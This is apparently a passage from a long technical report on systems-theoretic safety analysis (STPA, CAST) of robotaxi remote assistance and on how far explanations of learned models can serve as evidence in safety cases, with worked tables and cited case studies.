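Engineers traditionally handle complexity by splitting a system into parts, analysing each part alone and combining the results. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses weight as an example of where this works, because the parts can be weighed separately and their weights added. But this approach works only if each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole system. Safety often depends on how the parts interact, which engineers can't see by examining them separately.

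A mild example comes from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Ferries carry cars with their engines off, so the rental cars would not start when the boats docked, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device did what its designers intended, but that behaviour was wrong for a ferry. The same kind of mismatch destroyed the Mars Polar Lander, whose software treated a false signal from its unfolding legs as touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

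Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that software makes such accidents more common. Software contributes to a loss by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is dangerous, rather than by wearing out or breaking at random. Most software-related losses result from mistaken or missing requirements, and testing whether the software meets its requirements can't reveal these.

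STAMP still counts broken parts as causes of accidents, alongside bad designs, confused operators and careless management. Engineers usually define risk as the probability of a failure combined with its severity, but in STAMP Leveson defines it by how well the controls can enforce the limits on the system's behaviour.

### Controllers and process models

A controller is any person, machine or organisation that makes decisions to achieve a goal and carries them out by acting on something else. Its commands are called control actions, and the information it gets back is called feedback. It chooses its next command using its process model, which is its picture of the state of the thing it controls. A person's process model is a mental model, while a software controller's may be just a few stored variables. A safety constraint is a condition that the system must maintain, such as a minimum distance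 between two aircraft.

Leveson and Thomas use an airliner's automatic brakes as an example. The controller is a computer that must brake the aircraft after landing. Its feedback includes wheel speed, and its process model includes whether the aircraft is moving. On a slippery runway, the anti-skid system repeatedly releases and reapplies the brakes, and the measured wheel speed may briefly drop to zero. The computer could then record the aircraft as stopped and fail to brake, even though the aircraft is still rolling. The fault is in the process model, since the sensor reading is correct and the braking rule is sensible for a stopped aircraft.

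The same control loop repeats at higher levels. A pilot controls the braking computer, an airline controls its pilots through training and procedures, and a regulator controls the airline. Each controller has a process model that can be wrong. For example, a manager may believe that crews have been trained when they have not.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

Suppose a robotaxi with one passenger comes to a tarpaulin covering its lane on a two-way street. The perception software classifies it as plastic debris, with low confidence. The car stops and sends a remote assistant a request to proceed. Under the tarpaulin is a trench that a utility crew dug that morning, and the wind has blown the cones away.

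In the first step of STPA, analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. Here the main ones are injury to anyone, damage to the car and failure to deliver the passenger. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. It has to be something the designers can influence, so the trench is not a hazard in this sense. Two that fit are:

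- H-1: the car does not keep a safe distance from people, obstacles and ground that cannot carry it.
- H-2: the car stands where other traffic may hit it or where it blocks emergency vehicles.

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than seven to ten hazards and leaving the word "unsafe" out of them, because it hides the condition the analyst needs to specify. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a constraint. The car must keep a safe distance from such ground, and it must not stand where traffic may hit it. These constraints already conflict at the tarpaulin, where driving on risks H-1 and standing still risks H-2.

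The second step is to model the control structure, with the controllers arranged by authority. The brakes, steering and motor are at the bottom. The driving software commands them and gets feedback from the cameras, radar and laser scanners. The remote assistant is above the software and can approve the car's plan, refuse it, suggest another path or pass the case to a response team. The assistant's feedback is the car's request, which comes with camera images and whatever the software reports about the scene. Company management is above both. It sets staffing, training and procedures, decides which software to release, and learns what happens on the street through session records and incident reports. A regulator at the top issues permits and receives reports from the company.

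Companies would dispute the assistant's place in this hierarchy. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes assistants who answer requests from the car but do not continuously monitor it, and whose advice the driving software can reject. Aurora's driverless trucks similarly act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so, according to Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Philip Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* gives the industry definitions behind such statements. In remote assistance, a person advises a computer that remains in charge of driving and, implicitly, of safety, whereas in remote driving the person drives and takes primary responsibility for safety.

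A controller in STPA can have authority without always being obeyed. Air traffic control has authority over pilots, even though they may disregard it in an emergency. Similarly, an assistant whose "yes" sets a stationary car moving looks much like a controller, even if the software sometimes overrules it. Leveson and Thomas add that mistakes about who controls whom rarely change the results much. If an analyst treats the assistant's answer as information instead of a command, the fourth step still covers what happens when that information is wrong.

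In *Hazard Analysis of Action Loops for Automated Vehicle Remote Operation*, Kamaraj, Domeyer and Lee used STPA to examine cases where several operators jointly manage several vehicles. The control structure then has to specify which operator is responsible for which vehicle. Otherwise, two operators may each assume the other has responded.

### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, analysts work out when each control action would lead to a hazard. There are four types of unsafe control action. A controller may fail to give a needed command, give one that it should not, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue one for too long or stop it too soon. Leveson and Thomas say these categories are provably complete.

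| Type | Driving software: "drive on" | Remote assistant: "approve" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The car stays put while an ambulance is waiting behind it (H-2) | The assistant approves no way out while the car stands in fast traffic (H-2) |
| Given | The car drives onto the tarpaulin while it covers an open trench (H-1) | The assistant approves driving over the tarpaulin while it covers an open trench (H-1) |
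| Wrong time or order | The car pulls out around the tarpaulin before the oncoming lane is clear (H-1) | The assistant approves after a worker has stepped into the planned path (H-1) |
| Wrong duration | The car stays in the oncoming lane after passing the trench (H-1) | The approval stays in force after the scene has changed (H-1) |

The fourth type applies only to actions that continue over time. An assistant's approval is a single message, so the last entry arises only if the software treats the message as permission until further notice. The analyst therefore has to find out how the software stores an approval, which a designer may never have considered a safety question.

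Each entry describes the real state of the street, even if the car's software or the assistant has it wrong. Leveson and Thomas insist on this because such an error is a cause of the unsafe action, and causes are identified in the next step. They also tell analysts to assume the worst case, so the action in the second row still counts as unsafe even though a passenger might notice the trench and press the stop button.

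The first row shows why a car that stops whenever it is uncertain is not automatically safe. In STPA, failing to act can be as hazardous as acting wrongly.

### From an approval to a wrong process model

Inverting the second row gives another constraint: the assistant must not approve driving over a tarpaulin that covers an open trench. This is correct but almost useless on its own, because no assistant would knowingly approve that. In the fourth step, analysts build loss scenarios that explain why a controller would give the unsafe command anyway.

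Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons. The controller may break down, or it may follow a bad decision rule, such as a written procedure that allows assistants to approve any flat debris. It may receive an unsafe instruction from another controller, such as a supervisor who wants the queue cleared. Or its process model may be wrong. In this case the assistant thinks that the tarpaulin is litter lying on a sound road, and there are several ways this could come about:

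- The feedback is wrong. The request labels the object "plastic debris" and leaves out the low confidence, so a guess looks like a finding.
- The feedback is right but the assistant misreads it. Bricks hold down the corners of the tarpaulin, and the assistant takes them for rubbish.
- The feedback arrives late. The picture on the screen is several seconds old and shows the street before the wind lifted one edge.
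- The feedback doesn't exist. No camera can see under the tarpaulin, and the utility company's digging schedule never reaches the operations centre.

The approval also changes the software's process model from "debris, low confidence" to "clear to proceed", and the car drives into the trench. No component failed. The software requested help when its confidence was low, as its designers intended, the assistant answered promptly from the available pictures, and the car followed a valid answer.

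The companies' main safeguard is the software's ability to reject bad advice. This should work well when the car can detect the danger itself, such as a wall across the suggested path. But the car requests help because its software can't interpret the scene well enough, so the software is least able to catch a wrong answer to the question it sent. The assistant may also approve more readily, trusting the software to refuse anything dangerous. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a similar exchange in Austin in January 2026, when a Waymo car asked whether a stopped vehicle was a school bus with active signals, received the answer "No" and drove past it.

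In a worse scenario, the perception software classifies the tarpaulin as fresh asphalt with high confidence, so the car drives on without sending a request and no assistant sees the street. Human oversight that depends on requests covers only the situations that the software flags as difficult.

Loss scenarios also cover correct commands that are lost or carried out wrongly. The assistant may refuse, but the network drops the message. Or the assistant may suggest a path around the tarpaulin, but the software applies it on the wrong side. In the University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, analysts examine the messages that pass control of a vehicle from a fleet computer to a remote operator. For each message, they consider what would happen if the sender never sent it or the network lost it.

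### Which constraints could an explanation meet?

From these scenarios an analyst can derive constraints that designers and managers can act on.

| Constraint | Could an explanation meet it? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The request must show how the software has classified the obstruction, and from which readings | Yes | What the process model contains |
| The request must show how uncertain the classification is and what the sensors cannot see | Yes | How sure the software is |
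| The request must show the path and speed the car will take after an approval | Yes | What the car will do next |
| The software must send a request whenever it cannot confirm that the road ahead is sound | No | Detection |
| The car must be able to brake after an approval, and must do so if new readings contradict it | No | Braking authority |
| An approval must lapse after a few seconds, or sooner if the scene changes | No | Time limits |
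| If no answer comes by a deadline, the car must move out of danger by itself | No | Time to respond |
| Enough assistants must be on duty for the busiest minutes | No | Staffing |
| Someone must have the authority and means to move the car after a refusal | No | Authority |
| Current records of roadworks must reach the assistant | No | Missing feedback |
| Managers must learn of wrong approvals and correct what led to them | No | Management feedback |

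An explanation could meet three of the eleven constraints. Another analyst could divide the constraints differently and get a different count, but the reason explanations meet only some of them would be the same. In STAMP, an explanation is a form of feedback, and it can prevent an unsafe command only by improving a controller's process model. It can't repair a bad procedure, a lost message or a staff shortage, and it can't pass on information the system doesn't have. The car had no data about the ground under the tarpaulin, so an explanation could report only that the data was missing.

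That could still be enough to prevent the accident. An assistant who reads "surface under sheet not visible, plan: drive over at 15 km/h" has good reason to refuse or suggest a way round, far more than one who reads "debris ahead, proceed?" For this scenario, the first three constraints may be the cheapest protection available.

Explanations can also create hazards. If the car stopped because of an odd depth reading, but the screen gives plastic debris as the reason, the explanation is wrong feedback and a new cause of the unsafe approval. Explanations therefore need constraints too. They must be faithful and arrive in time, and the assistant must be able to understand them before answering. Experiments are needed to find out whether people use accurate explanations well or simply approve what the machine proposes.

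*AV-PsySafe*, by Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, adapts STPA to cover psychological harm to people in automated vehicles. It describes a hypothetical case in which a car swerves during a lane change and its passenger asks to take over. The system refuses and displays a message about a brake malfunction that is too generic to understand in the time available. A clearer message would have told the passenger what was wrong, but it would not have given them control of the car.

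Time limits on remote assistance matter more than connection speed. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A pedestrian covers about 35 centimetres in 250 milliseconds. If the assistant takes ten seconds to assess the scene and decide, the pedestrian covers 14 metres and the approval is out of date. A longer explanation may make this worse by adding reading time. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven US companies, found no federal standard or research on how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous. Aurora addresses the time limit by requiring its trucks to stay safe without any reply, for example by pulling off the motorway.

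Staffing raises a similar problem. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be enough on an ordinary afternoon, but a power cut that disables a city's traffic lights could make 300 cars request help at once. If every assistant were free and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait two and a half minutes. Outsiders can't check how close the companies come to this because all seven refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Tiredness also affects capacity. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, and the company gives them fatigue training and lets them report when they are too tired to work.

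Companies give their remote staff different levels of authority. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (The Star, 2026) reports that only Waymo's US-based event response team can move a stopped vehicle. An assistant who correctly refuses to let the car cross the tarpaulin may therefore have to wait for someone else to get it out of the traffic. Tesla told Senator Markey's office that its operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Remote driving would solve the problem of the stranded car, but it would also add new control actions to analyse.

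### Working backwards from a loss

The last constraint in the table concerns managers, whose decisions often come to light only after an accident. In CAST, investigators model the same kind of control structure as in STPA but start from a loss that has happened. For each controller, they work out what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable given its process model at the time. Leveson distinguishes three levels of cause: the events themselves, the conditions that led directly to them (such as a design flaw or an operator's mistake), and the systemic reasons those conditions existed.

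Her example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. As designed, a protection system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped the gas. No safety device failed before the reactor burst. The operators had added heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and nothing showed them how fast the temperature was rising.

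Operators and designers both believed that the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene. This had once been true, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had tested it again, even after similar incidents at other Shell sites. An investigator who stopped at the second level would blame the operators for adding heat. An investigator who went on to the third level would ask why the company had no effective check on changes to the catalyst, and why inexperienced operators had written the restart instructions. A control system that explained its actions might have shown the operators that the gas outlet was shut, but its designers would have built the same false belief about the catalyst into it.

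*What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us about accident causation* (2019) lists CAST as one of four widely used systems methods, along with AcciMap, FRAM and HFACS, a scheme for classifying human error. Leveson and Thomas put HFACS among the traditional methods that treat accidents as chains of failures, so the boundary between systems methods and traditional ones is disputed.

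### Learned components

In its early steps, STPA can treat a neural network like any other controller. An analyst doesn't need to know how driving software works to specify that it must not send the car onto ground that cannot support it. The fourth step is harder because the analyst has to explain in each scenario why the process model was wrong. In the airliner example, Leveson and Thomas trace a missed touchdown to causes such as wheels sliding on a wet runway. If a network labels a tarpaulin as asphalt, the analyst may be able to report the mistake but not explain it.

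*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, most often driverless cars. Seventeen of the papers modified the method or combined it with another. Qi and colleagues found two gaps. First, according to their table, only two papers modelled the system's development as well as its operation, although the cause of a network's error may lie in its training data or design. Second, every paper treated a whole network as a single component.

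Their extension, DeepSTPA, addresses both. It adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, with the developers as controllers. In the tarpaulin case, the control structure would include the people who label training images, and one constraint might be that any object an assistant has had to identify must be added to the training set. DeepSTPA also models how each layer of the network processes the data, so that analysts can look for causes inside the network. Qi and colleagues tried it on an emergency braking system that had learned by trial and error, and compared the result with an earlier STPA study of emergency braking.

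The first extension fits STAMP well, because a developer who chooses training data makes decisions that affect safety and needs feedback about the results. The second is harder to justify, because Leveson and Thomas define control as purposeful decision-making, and a layer of a network has no goal or responsibility of its own. Knowing which layer failed to preserve information about an object may help an engineer repair the network, but STPA can use that knowledge only after interpretability research provides it. The comparison also mainly covers control structures, on the reasoning that a more detailed structure may reveal more unsafe actions, but the added detail is not in itself evidence that the car is safer.

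*Managing Trustworthiness in Advanced Autonomous Systems* (2025), which covers learned components in aircraft, argues that observing a system's behaviour can reveal its capabilities but not its limits. It therefore uses systems-theoretic analysis to define properties for the whole aircraft, and translates them into subsystem specifications that engineers can verify by conventional means. This is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to rely on the parts around the AI. Leveson says little about learned components in her 2026 paper, but she expects AI to worsen the problems of operators who supervise automation they don't fully understand.

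### Analysts, numbers and comparisons

The results of STPA depend on who carries it out. The four types of unsafe control action may be complete, but no list covers all the situations in which an action becomes unsafe, and an analyst who has never seen a tarpaulin over a trench may not think of one. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way to build scenarios, intended to guide beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers find gaps. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) reports that practitioners have tested the approach for eight years, but that becoming proficient still takes training and practice with a qualified instructor. A reviewer can use the formal structure to notice that nobody has considered late feedback to the assistant, but analysts still need to know about roadworks to think of the tarpaulin.

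STPA also produces no failure rate. Its defenders argue that a rate for software would be meaningless, because software does not fail at random. To show how misleading such figures can be, Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose maker calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of these batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

The estimate in this example was bad, but estimates can still be useful. A robotaxi with unchanging software meets obstructions with some frequency and mishandles some fraction of them, and a regulator has good reason to ask what that fraction is. STPA can help by defining what to count. For instance, an unneeded stop and a missed hazard are different unsafe control actions, and Salako and Muhammad showed how misleading a record can be if it mixes the two. But STPA cannot determine how often either one occurs, or how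 confident engineers should be that no dangerous fault remains. That level of confidence is the most important figure when they use prior confidence to shorten testing. Finding and fixing forty scenarios should raise it, but nobody has a formula for how much.

Without rates it is also hard to decide what to fix first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could lead to, which puts a very unlikely cause of death above a daily cause of minor injuries. Some of the papers that Qi and colleagues surveyed add numbers by combining STPA with other methods, such as one for estimating human reliability on autonomous ships. The quality of those numbers depends on the added method and its data.

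The evidence that STPA finds more hazards than older methods is weaker than its advocates once suggested. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in all the many evaluations so far, STPA had found everything the traditional methods found and much more, at lower cost. In 2026 Leveson is more cautious about HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team looks for deviations such as "no flow" in a pipe. She says that very few scientific studies compare the two methods, that the published ones have methodological weaknesses, and that inexperienced STPA teams have often been compared with expert HAZOP teams.

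The comparison she considers best, by Jamal and colleagues in 2022, concerned a system for removing carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. A HAZOP team had analysed the system before it went into service and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because a gas supply valve did not close when another unit shut down, and the HAZOP had not identified that it needed to. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire then analysed the same design information and found the problem, with less than half as many people and in less than half the time. Both methods found the ordinary physical failures, but STPA was better at finding missing logic, missing feedback and operators' mistaken assumptions about the automation.

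This is encouraging for robotaxis, where such problems are likely to be common. But the result comes from a single plant, and John Thomas, who helped to develop STPA, appears to have co-written the study. The choice of case also favoured STPA. The main test was an incident that HAZOP had already missed, so HAZOP could not have outperformed STPA on it. Hazards that the HAZOP team had found and removed could no longer cause incidents, so the test did not count them. Leveson also gives no number of STPA recommendations to compare with HAZOP's 436, so it is unclear how many unnecessary ones came with the one that mattered. A fairer trial would give both teams several new designs and compare their lists with what went wrong over the following years.

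## Where do explanations count as evidence in a safety case?

Hazard analysis gives engineers a list of things a car must not do. Before the car carries passengers, they also have to persuade other people, such as a regulator or their company's safety board, that it won't do them. They usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UK rules make safety cases compulsory in the nuclear industry, as *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) notes. Explanations can be part of the evidence, but their value depends on the claim they have to support.

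### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that somebody could dispute, such as "the detector misses no more than one pedestrian in 10,000". Evidence is anything a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report or a mathematical proof, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the two. The top claim is usually too broad to test directly, so engineers divide it into narrower claims until each has its own evidence. Many draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with rectangles for claims, circles for evidence and a diamond under any claim that still needs work.

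Some steps in the tree are deductive, meaning the upper claim must be true if the claims below it are. Others are inductive, meaning the lower claims only make the upper claim more likely. Test results can support a claim about future driving only inductively, so a reviewer has to judge how far the results apply beyond the tests.

Suppose that hazard analysis has produced a requirement for a robotaxi's pedestrian detector. Inside the ODD, it must report anyone near the car's path soon enough for the car to stop, and it may miss no more than one person in 10,000. In the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the top claim for a learned component is that it satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in a defined environment. Whether one in 10,000 is low enough is a question for the safety case of the whole car. A fragment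 for the detector might look like this:

| Claim | What an explanation could add | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The training and test images represent the people, streets and light in the ODD | Training images that contributed to particular errors | Counts by place, light and type of pedestrian, and checks on the labels |
| The detector misses no more than one pedestrian in 10,000 | Nothing | Tests on about 30,000 independent pedestrians without a miss |
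| The detector responds to people and not to their surroundings | Heat maps of the parts of each image that affected the output | Tests with people in unusual places and with empty crossings |
| Small changes to an image do not hide a pedestrian | Examples of small changes that do | Systematic tests, or proofs that cover a whole range of changes |
| The operator will notice if the detector gets worse in service | Changes in the heat maps over time | Records of missed pedestrians, and somebody with the job of acting on them |

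The miss rate matters most, and explanations provide no evidence about it. But the assessor also needs reasons to think that the measured rate will hold on other streets. A detector that had learned to look for zebra crossings might pass every test in a city where people use them, then miss someone who crosses between parked cars. The claim about surroundings is meant to rule this out, and explanations look most useful as evidence for that claim.

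### An explanation needs its own argument

A heat map supports that claim only if it shows what really affected the detector. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, wrote a reusable argument for cases like this. Its top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and developers have to support three claims beneath it:

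- **Method:** the technique gives the type of explanation the project needs and is faithful enough to the model.
- **Context:** the explanation reaches the right audience, in the right setting and at the right time. A diagnostic system may have to explain every prediction to a clinician, for example, while a self-driving car may need to explain itself only after an incident.
- **Format:** the audience can understand it.

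Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a system that DeepMind built to diagnose retinal disease. One neural network turns an eye scan into a map of tissue types, and another turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians already work in this order, so they can follow the system's logic and inspect the map. Ward and Habli call the explanation faithful by definition because it is the system's logic itself.

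This is right about the order of the steps. The second network works from the map, so a clinician who finds a mistake in the map has found a possible cause of a wrong diagnosis. But neither network is interpretable. The second could still produce a wrong diagnosis from a correct map, and the clinician couldn't check how it did so.

The pattern also covers only interpretability. Ward and Habli tell developers to start by asking why their project needs it, but leave a more concrete link between interpretability and safety properties to later work. A developer could therefore complete the whole argument without showing that the system is safer.

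### Finding faults during development

Engineers might use explanations to find faults, check that a model relies on sensible features, monitor it in service or reconstruct incidents. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar et al., 2024) reviews the research on driving and sorts it into five groups: interpretable design, which produces models that people can read; surrogates, which are simpler models that imitate an opaque one; auxiliary explanations, which accompany the system's decisions; interpretable monitoring, which checks the system as it runs; and interpretable validation, which helps people test it. Kuznietsov and colleagues consider explainability necessary for trustworthy driving but not enough to achieve it. Their groups describe techniques, and one technique can be evidence for different claims, depending on its purpose. For example,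 a surrogate might help an engineer find a fault or an investigator reconstruct a crash.

The most detailed worked example comes from medicine. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) built a partial safety case for a neural network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, but leaving it in too long keeps the patient at risk of pneumonia. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.923 and the best readable model 0.827. The team chose the network for its performance and used explanation methods to make up for its opacity.

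They were unsure whether to train it on patients whose tubes had gone back in within 48 hours, since doctors may have removed some of those tubes too early. They trained one version with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two versions disagreed. The version trained with them wrongly predicted that this patient was ready. To find out which training patients had contributed to the error, the team used influence functions, which estimate the effect of each one without retraining the network every time:

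influence of z = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the network's error on one patient, ∇L describes how that error changes as the network's weights change, and H describes how the total error curves around the trained weights. If the result is positive, giving patient z more weight in training would make the test prediction worse. Three of the 15 most harmful training patients had needed their tubes put back in, and Jia and colleagues excluded all patients in that group.

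This evidence is thin because it concerns a single test patient, the two versions differed only slightly in overall accuracy, and whether three out of 15 is a lot depends on how common such patients were in the training data. Even so, fault-finding is the best-supported use of explanations, mainly because a false lead does little harm. Engineers can retrain the model and measure whether it has improved, and the safety case can rely on that measurement instead of the explanation. Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid also supports this use.

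### Checking that a model relies on sensible features

Jia and colleagues also wanted to show that the network based its predictions on medically relevant information. They used DeepLIFT, which compares the activity of each artificial neuron with its activity in a reference case and traces the difference back to the inputs. On average across all patients, the sedation score had the most influence on the predictions, followed by the fraction of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. Ethnicity, gender and age had almost no effect. The clinicians they consulted agreed with the ranking, which also largely matched a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators.

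A check like this could expose a network that relied on ethnicity. It is weaker evidence that the network is right, because a ranking shows which inputs matter but not whether the network uses them correctly. An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the network relies on different inputs. Jia and colleagues accept that explanations only describe what a model does, and they leave clinicians to judge whether its reasons are good.

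Heat maps of pedestrians have the same weakness. Kuznietsov and colleagues cite research in which detectors were more likely to miss children and people with darker skin. A detector could produce a perfect-looking heat map for every child it found and still miss too many other children. Engineers would discover this only by counting misses separately for each group.

To test robustness, Jia and colleagues generated counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a case that change the prediction. For one 78-year-old patient, the network strongly favoured continued ventilation. Each of the three counterfactuals changed at least five of the 25 inputs, which the team took as a sign of robustness for that patient. But the search may have missed a smaller change that would also flip the prediction, so counterfactuals can't show that a model is robust, although they can reveal that it is fragile.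 Because the team had examined only one patient, they marked the robustness claim as unfinished.

Feature rankings and counterfactuals are therefore better evidence against a model than for it. In the finished diagram, three of the six pieces of evidence come from explanation methods, two are reasons for choosing those methods, and one is the comparison of test performance. Jia and colleagues see no role for explanations in showing that the software is built correctly. They also say the evidence is not enough to justify using the network on patients, and such systems will often need clinical trials.

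### Monitoring in service

In the UK's National Health Service (NHS), two safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require a log of hazards, a clinical safety case and monitoring after release. They don't define how developers should provide evidence about an AI model's reasoning. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes to fill this gap without adding any new documents. The author, a nurse and independent researcher, sets a checkpoint at each of five stages:

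| Stage | Explanation evidence |
|---|---|
| Hazard identification | An overall ranking of the inputs, to reveal bias or an odd dependence |
| Validation and verification | Explanations of individual predictions, compared with clinical expectations |
| Clinical evaluation | Evidence that clinicians can understand and use the explanations |
| Risk control | A summary that links the model's reasoning to the safety argument |
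| Surveillance after release | Regular checks on whether the explanations have changed |

Gigiu illustrates the scheme with a simulated model that predicts sepsis. At the first checkpoint, the ranking shows that the model relies too much on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss unusual cases. The developers log this as a hazard, add data, retrain the model and get a better-balanced ranking. But the example doesn't report how many sepsis cases the model missed before and after retraining, so a reviewer couldn't tell whether the better explanation came with a better model.

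The last checkpoint is the most original, and it addresses the problem that operators of a deployed system may not find out for a long time which of its outputs were wrong. If a pedestrian detector's heat maps moved from people's outlines to the road surface, engineers could investigate before anyone was hurt. However, the maps might also change harmlessly when people put on winter coats. Missed pedestrians are the main danger, but when the detector reports nothing, the operator has no reason to look at a heat map.

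The evidence for monitoring is weak. Gigiu's example is simulated, and the network Jia and colleagues studied had not been in operation. Neither work tests whether changes in explanations warn earlier or more reliably than simpler signals, such as how often the camera and radar disagree.

### Reconstructing incidents

Ward points out in *Interpretability requirements* that projects need interpretability for different reasons. One project may have to explain accidents afterwards for legal purposes. In another, an accident may be unacceptable, so engineers need to predict the model's behaviour beforehand. Only the ability to predict behaviour helps to show that a car is safe before its first trip. Explaining accidents afterwards supports a different claim, that the operator will learn from incidents and correct their causes.

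That claim depends first on good records. Investigators need the sensor data, the system's internal classifications and the exact version of the software, because an explanation generated from an updated network may not apply to the one in the crash. With these records, they can often establish what the system detected and when, as they did after the 2018 Uber crash. An explanation method might then suggest why the network misread the scene. Neither Ward and Habli nor Jia and colleagues test such a method on a real accident, so for now the claim rests on the value of the records.

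### Explanations as a safety measure

An explanation can also be part of the system, as when a clear request helps a remote assistant refuse a dangerous plan. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) take this view in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a proposal for the US Department of Defense. Their top claim is that a system will achieve its intended outcomes, within its defined scope and throughout its life, without unacceptable risks. They describe explainability as one way to control some of those risks, because it may help users avoid a mishap.

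The safety case therefore has to show that assistants refuse bad plans because of the explanations. An assessor who reads 50 clear explanations learns only that the screen produces them. To get the missing evidence, developers need trials with the people who will use the screen, under realistic time pressure and with some of the explanations wrong.

Proposals for the nuclear industry also start from the whole system. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, finds that hazard analysis is very difficult when the AI's task isn't fully specified and nobody can follow how it decides. The report recommends analysing the entire system, including its operators, before the AI component, rather than asking the AI to explain itself. Operators may have to diagnose the AI's faults as they emerge, so Adelard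 also recommends human-factors work to help them trust it appropriately. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues for the safety of the whole system.

The robot that Luckcuck and colleagues designed for nuclear waste stores comes closest to producing explanations that are direct evidence of safety. Its planner follows written rules, one of which keeps the robot a set distance from the waste drums. An inspector can ask why the robot can't go to a point beside a drum. The software runs the request through the planner without moving the robot and reports the rule that blocked it. Since the same planner makes the real decisions, the answer is in effect a test result.

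The inspector's question is still a single test. Luckcuck and colleagues also recommend model checking, in which a program examines every state the planner could reach and can prove that it never chooses to break the rule. The question is more useful for confirming that engineers wrote the right rule. Neither method checks whether the robot's map shows the drums in the right places. The robot was only a design when Luckcuck and colleagues described it.

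### What voluntary standards ask for

The voluntary engineering standards mainly require an argument and leave developers to decide which evidence it needs. The first edition of UL 4600, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), which has since been replaced, requires a safety case built from claims. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, each clause sets a requirement and then lists prompts to keep developers from overlooking something important. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, said that nobody could design a vehicle from the standard, but that it forced companies to structure their argument.

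The current edition of ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive standard for AI, dates from December 2024. According to passages quoted by Critical Systems Labs, it sets out principles for a "project-specific assurance argument" because no detailed requirements could guarantee an acceptably low risk. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the standard to an object detector much like the one in the table. Under either standard, a developer who wants to include heat maps therefore has to argue that they are relevant.

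York's guidance is more specific about where explanations belong. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes two linked processes. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system in eight phases, from defining where it will operate to verifying that it works there. AMLAS covers the learned components. In both, developers complete argument patterns with their own evidence. AMLAS sets safety requirements for a learned component's performance and robustness. Explainability requirements can come from a separate process that deals with a system's social acceptability.

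Developers can still make explainability a safety requirement if they can justify it. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) quotes guidance, apparently from AMLAS, that describes interpretability as a "soft constraint" and requires any such constraint to be "clearly linked to safety outcomes". Ward and Habli's pattern leaves this link open. ISO/IEC's general specification on the aims and methods of explainability, TS 6254 (2025), may help developers choose a method, but they would still have to connect that method to a hazard.

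### Doubt about the argument itself

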